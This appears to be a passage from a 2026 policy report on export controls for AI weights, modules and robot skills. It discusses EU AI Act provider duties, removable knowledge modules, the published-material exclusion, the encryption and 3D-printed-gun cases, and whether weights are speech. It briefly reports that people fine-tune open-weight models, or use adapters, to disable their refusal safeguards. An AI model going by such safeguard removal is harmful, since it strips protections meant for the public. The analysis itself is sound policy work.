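Model developers have fewer options. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping part of a model on the developer's own servers, so that customers can't run the model by themselves. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody knows how much harder it is to reconstruct a larger one. Developers could also tie a model to particular secure hardware, though this would suit only a few kinds of customer. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights alone which model it was derived from. If officials obtained a copy of a military model,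 this could help them prove that it came from a licensed one.

### Who becomes responsible under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a product safety law, but it has detailed rules on who is responsible when someone changes a system's use. These rules start from the system's "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider, usually the developer, intends, including the context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions and other material.

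Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a customer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose a European warehouse bought robots to move boxes, then used their cameras and onboard model to evaluate its workers' performance. The Act treats that use as high-risk, so the warehouse would take on the provider's duties.

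The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it has to help the new provider. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, specified what this help includes. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if it clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

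Export law could borrow the idea that whoever changes the use takes over the duties. The logistics firm would then know that it, not the seller, had to apply for permission before using the robots to handle shells. But whether the use had changed would depend largely on how the seller described the intended purpose. Handling shells would clearly be a change from "moving goods in civilian warehouses" but arguably not from "general physical work". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose models and agents can be especially hard to discern.

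The Act also leaves gaps in the areas that most concern export officials. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover the shell-handling robots. Article 25 normally requires a company that supplies tools or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the help it will give. Anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The developer of an open-source patrol module would therefore not have to make such an agreement with the warehouse.

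Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. Later training by the original developer doesn't create a new model, however much computation it takes, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

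The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that most people who adapt a model would not have to document it. A high threshold is sensible for that purpose but would be of little use for security. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, a third of the original training is 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the buyer who fine-tuned it on chemical weapons could do more than 600 times as much training before becoming a provider.

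### The case for controlling only modules

Congress told officials to control exports only as far as necessary, and most uses of a general-purpose model or robot are harmless. A module for a single military task has far fewer uses. If controls covered only the module, exporters could tell which file needed a licence, and everyone else could go on selling and adapting the base product.

Roland and colleagues showed how a developer might build a model to suit such a rule. They trained a model with 800 million parameters and four removable modules of 49.2 million parameters each. Three modules were for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and the fourth was for Lisp, a programming language used as a stand-in for specialised code. During training, text on each subject always updated that subject's module, but updated the rest of the model only about half the time.

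Removing a module left the model about as weak in that subject as if it had never seen the material. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens restored much less of the ability than in a model that had learned the subject before the knowledge was suppressed. A developer could publish the base model and supply the virology module only to approved laboratories. BIS could then list the module without deciding whether the whole model was "specially designed" for anything.

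The researchers tested the method on models of up to 5 billion parameters, and they don't know how later training that turns a model into a useful assistant would affect the separation. The method may also fail if a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, as Moonshot's experience with hacking suggests.

Opponents of a rule limited to modules can reply that a module is very easy to copy. At two bytes per number, each of these modules would take up about 98 megabytes. A connection of 127 kilobytes a second would need six months to copy a trillion-parameter model but could copy one of these modules in 13 minutes. If one approved laboratory leaked the virology module, anyone with the public base model could restore the missing ability.

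A new skill may also have no supplier to license. Developers already create agent skills from documents, demonstrations and records of an agent's earlier work. A capable model could write its own instructions for a task, then test and correct them. The user would then have a skill that nobody had exported, and could delete it before an inspection and have the model write it again afterwards.

A list of dangerous modules would also miss those that only give access to capabilities the base model already has. An adapter that stops a model from refusing requests may contain no information about weapons, and people use such adapters for fiction and security research as well as for harm. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Listing every such adapter would burden many harmless users and do little to stop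 someone from making another.

The case for controlling only modules is therefore strongest when the base product lacks the ability and the module is hard to make. A developer could support the claim that the base model lacks the ability by letting officials fine-tune it and give it reference documents, within an agreed limit on data and computing power. If the model gained the ability within that limit, officials would have to consider controlling the model itself, or access to it. The robot's patrol skill is a better candidate for a module rule than a page of text, because its developer probably needs recordings from the right kind of machine and many hours of trials. The case for such a rule would weaken if owners began sharing patrol skills as freely as they now share dances.

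## Published weights and code

Most countries exclude published software and technology from export control. In the United States, for example, someone who posts a robot's patrol software online for anyone to download will usually not need an export licence, even if sending the same file privately to a foreign army would require one. The exclusion lets libraries and scientific journals share research without export licences, but it also covers the weights of some of the most capable AI models.

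### What counts as published

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology is outside the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include libraries, open conferences, subscriptions anyone can buy, and public websites. The University of Pittsburgh's staff guide, *Education and Research*, says that hardware cannot be "publicly available" and that the State Department's weapons rules similarly exclude data in the "public domain". The EU's control list also exempts public-domain material, and China's draft would exempt technology that is already public.

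Publishing can be lawful even when it is the first time the material leaves the country. An older official supplement, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, gives the example of a scientist who sends a paper on a listed technology to a foreign publisher. The scientist needs no licence, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The law therefore restricts publication less than disclosure to a single customer. The Harvard Law Review traces this to the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

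Whether an AI model's weights count as published depends largely on the developer's licence terms. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) made this point about the exclusion of published weights from entry 4E091. Meta's terms for Llama 2 let people copy and redistribute the model but prohibit military use. Because these terms restrict use but not sharing, the model probably counts as published. A licence that forbade sharing would have the opposite result. A download page with an application form is harder to judge. The weights are arguably public if the developer approves everyone who applies, but not if it turns away applicants from certain countries.

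The section does not mention the owner's consent, so the exclusion, read literally, could cover leaked weights too, although the person who leaked them may have broken other laws. In 2023, for example, Meta gave the first Llama only to approved researchers, and a copy was on a file-sharing network within about a week.

### Encryption source code in the 1990s

The American government once refused to apply this exclusion to encryption. In the early 1990s the State Department controlled encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

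President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in December 1996, but the restrictions largely remained in place. Posting listed source code online counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it, while the same code on paper was not controlled. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, asked officials about material for his course on computers and the law. They said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained listed software. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried about whether he could admit foreign students to the class.

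The distinction was easy to exploit. In 1997 supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, exported its source code as printed books totaling more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Bernstein won at first. In August 1997 Judge Marilyn Patel found that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. She suspended her order during the government's appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her in May 1999. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules required scientists to get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

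In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew that opinion less than five months after it was issued so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and a district court dismissed the case in 2003.

Junger appealed, and in *Junger v. Daley*, a ruling that still stands, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, even though a computer can also run it. He compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. But he accepted that national security can outweigh this protection. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce the harm "in a direct and material way". The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met this standard, and sent the case back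 because the rules had changed.

These cases did not settle whether code is speech, though they are often cited as if they had. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion, and *Junger* binds federal courts in only four states.

The new rules of January 2000 let anyone publish encryption source code online without a review once they had emailed the government a copy or the web address. The code remained legally controlled. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), a paper for research universities, quotes the rule that listed encryption software stayed under the EAR "even when publicly available". *Technology and software* (2016), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), still relied on a licence exception for such code. Later that year BIS removed the code from the EAR if the publisher had given notice, and in 2021 it dropped the notice requirement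 for code that uses standard cryptography. Encryption hardware and many unpublished programs stayed on the list, so router makers still use cryptographic activation.

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on digital goods have fared far worse than controls on physical ones. Encryption is a good example, but controls on weights may fare differently. A competent programmer abroad could write encryption software from published mathematics, while rebuilding a leading AI model from a description takes a great deal of computing power.

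### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for the Liberator, a pistol that a 3D printer could make almost entirely from plastic. People reportedly downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department told the group to remove them. The files gave a controlled use to an ordinary printer that could also make toys or spare parts.

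The group sued, arguing that the files were speech. In 2016 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. The majority reasoned that a temporary ban would harm the group only temporarily, but nobody could take the files back once they were published. It did not decide whether the files were speech.

The Trump administration settled the case in 2018 and agreed to allow publication of the files. Several states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due. In 2020 the government moved most civilian guns from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Posting the files would then have put them outside export control, so BIS wrote an exception to the exclusion for published material. The states sued again because they considered the exception too weak. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let the change go ahead,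 holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The exception, which was not in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), covers only files posted online that are "ready for insertion" into a printer or machine tool to produce a gun, or its frame or receiver. A book on gunmaking remains published technology. BIS has therefore controlled the file that needs no further skill to use and left the general-purpose machine uncontrolled.

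A robot's patrol skill is much like a gun file, since the robot's owner can load it and the robot will start work. BIS could write a similar paragraph for skills that are ready to load and perform a listed military task. But a gun file makes one recognisable object, while a patrol skill could be used to guard a school or a missile depot. The exception also does nothing about copies people downloaded in 2013 or files that foreigners post abroad.

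### What officials can still reach after release

A developer that publishes its weights doesn't know who its users are, so it can't screen them. It can post a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and it has no accounts to suspend. After publication, every change is an owner modification or a third-party module.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work in this situation, but only at the right "chokepoints", where a government can still block something a user needs. Hardware is an obvious candidate under existing law. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up more than 1 terabyte, which requires at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A foreign army could rent that many without coming near the November 2026 threshold of about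 758. Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies the army runs at once, but probably can't stop it from running one.

Officials can also regulate private work on a public model. If an American contractor fine-tunes published weights to plan drone routes and sends the result to one foreign customer, the catch-all clauses could apply to the new weights because they aren't public.

In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List in order to protect investment in American models. A listing would make it harder for a company to buy American chips, which it may need for its next model, but everyone else could go on using the weights it had already published.

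Control would be most effective before release, while the developer still has the only copies, but BIS has little authority at that stage. Even if BIS put a model on the control list, the developer could take the weights outside the EAR by posting them. An "is informed" letter has the same problem, because it covers only items subject to the EAR. BIS might argue that weights remain subject to the EAR until they go online, although its older guidance on scientific papers suggests otherwise. BIS would have to change the exclusion for published material before it could confidently require a license for publication.

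### The case for leaving publication free

Researchers depend on published weights for many experiments that a company's chat window doesn't allow, including tests of how well safeguards survive fine-tuning. Businesses also have practical reasons to use them, including the analysis of sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing, according to the British law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026).

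Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. This matters most to small organisations that would struggle to get into a vetted-access programme.

Licensing would be hard to combine with openness. An article in Just Security points out that developers would have to identify their users, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. If anyone can download a file, a ban on giving it to Russian military intelligence in practice prohibits publishing it.

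Foreign competition is perhaps the best argument against American controls. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Hedlin adds that the overall gap is narrowing, and that most of the capable open models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, are Chinese.

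If an American open model is no better than Chinese ones, banning its publication would withhold little that people can't already download. According to another Just Security article, such restrictions would push users worldwide towards Chinese models without slowing China down. The argument would not apply to an American company publishing weights as good as the best closed model's, because that release would immediately close the gap between open and closed models.

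### The case for review before release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) emphasise in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall open models and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards. Officials therefore can't correct the mistake of letting a dangerous model through, whereas wrongly delaying a harmless one deprives the public of some months of use.

A delay of a few months can also be useful in itself. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer could give the companies that maintain the software three months of access to fix the worst flaws before it publishes the weights. The plan would fail if a foreign developer published an equally capable model in the second month, but the fixes made by then would still help.

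Few of those calling for controls want a ban. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes the same mandatory safety testing for Chinese models as for any others. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but sees no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. Anthropic supports open models where the risks are limited and wants mandatory testing for sufficiently powerful ones. It sells closed models, so it would gain from restrictions on open ones. Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that limits on access may favour large AI companies.

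The argument from foreign competition would weaken if China stopped publishing its best models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "controllability", and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance them. China's October draft would favour openness by giving open releases an automatic licence, but the ministries could later make that licence harder to get.

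A review before release seems worthwhile if a model is well ahead of anything already public, provided that officials test it after fine-tuning and not just as the developer trained it. If the model only matches what people can already download, the review would take time and achieve very little.

### What a government could lawfully restrict

BIS chose to exclude published material from export controls, and it has already made exceptions for encryption and gun files. It could add another for published weights. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on gun files suggests that opponents would have trouble challenging the procedure BIS used, so they would probably have to bring constitutional claims.

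No American court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare argues the opposite for language models, reasoning that they are made from human expression and model it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* questions whether a chatbot's answers are messages from any human, but acknowledges that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

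The reasoning in *Junger* doesn't fit weights well, because almost nobody reads weights to learn what their author thinks. Some protection still seems likely in certain cases. For example, if a government banned a model because its output criticised the president, a court would surely see the ban as censorship, regardless of the file format.

Even if weights are speech, *Junger* would allow some regulation. The government would have to show that its rule materially reduced a real harm, which would be difficult if anyone could download an equally capable Chinese model for free. The capability gap between open and closed models therefore affects whether a rule would survive in court, as well as whether it is good policy.

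Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the question is unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, since courts might strike down a system without them after years of litigation. The protections would need to address faults like those Judge Fletcher found in the encryption rules. The Supreme Court supplied a model in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly if they wanted to stop a film, and prove their case there.

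A law could set a public test for which models need review before their weights are published, and give officials 30 days to examine each one. If officials objected, they would have to persuade a judge, in private if the evidence described how to make a nerve agent. If they missed the deadline, the developer could publish the weights. The current American arrangements are much less clear. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration had not released its framework for reviewing AI models, which left developers unsure which models it covered. If the government required review under such a framework before developers could publish weights, the "boundless discretion" objection would be hard to answer.

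Courts have occasionally stopped the publication of dangerous technical information. In March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material. An order against publishing a model's weights could end the same way if a developer in another country released a comparable model.
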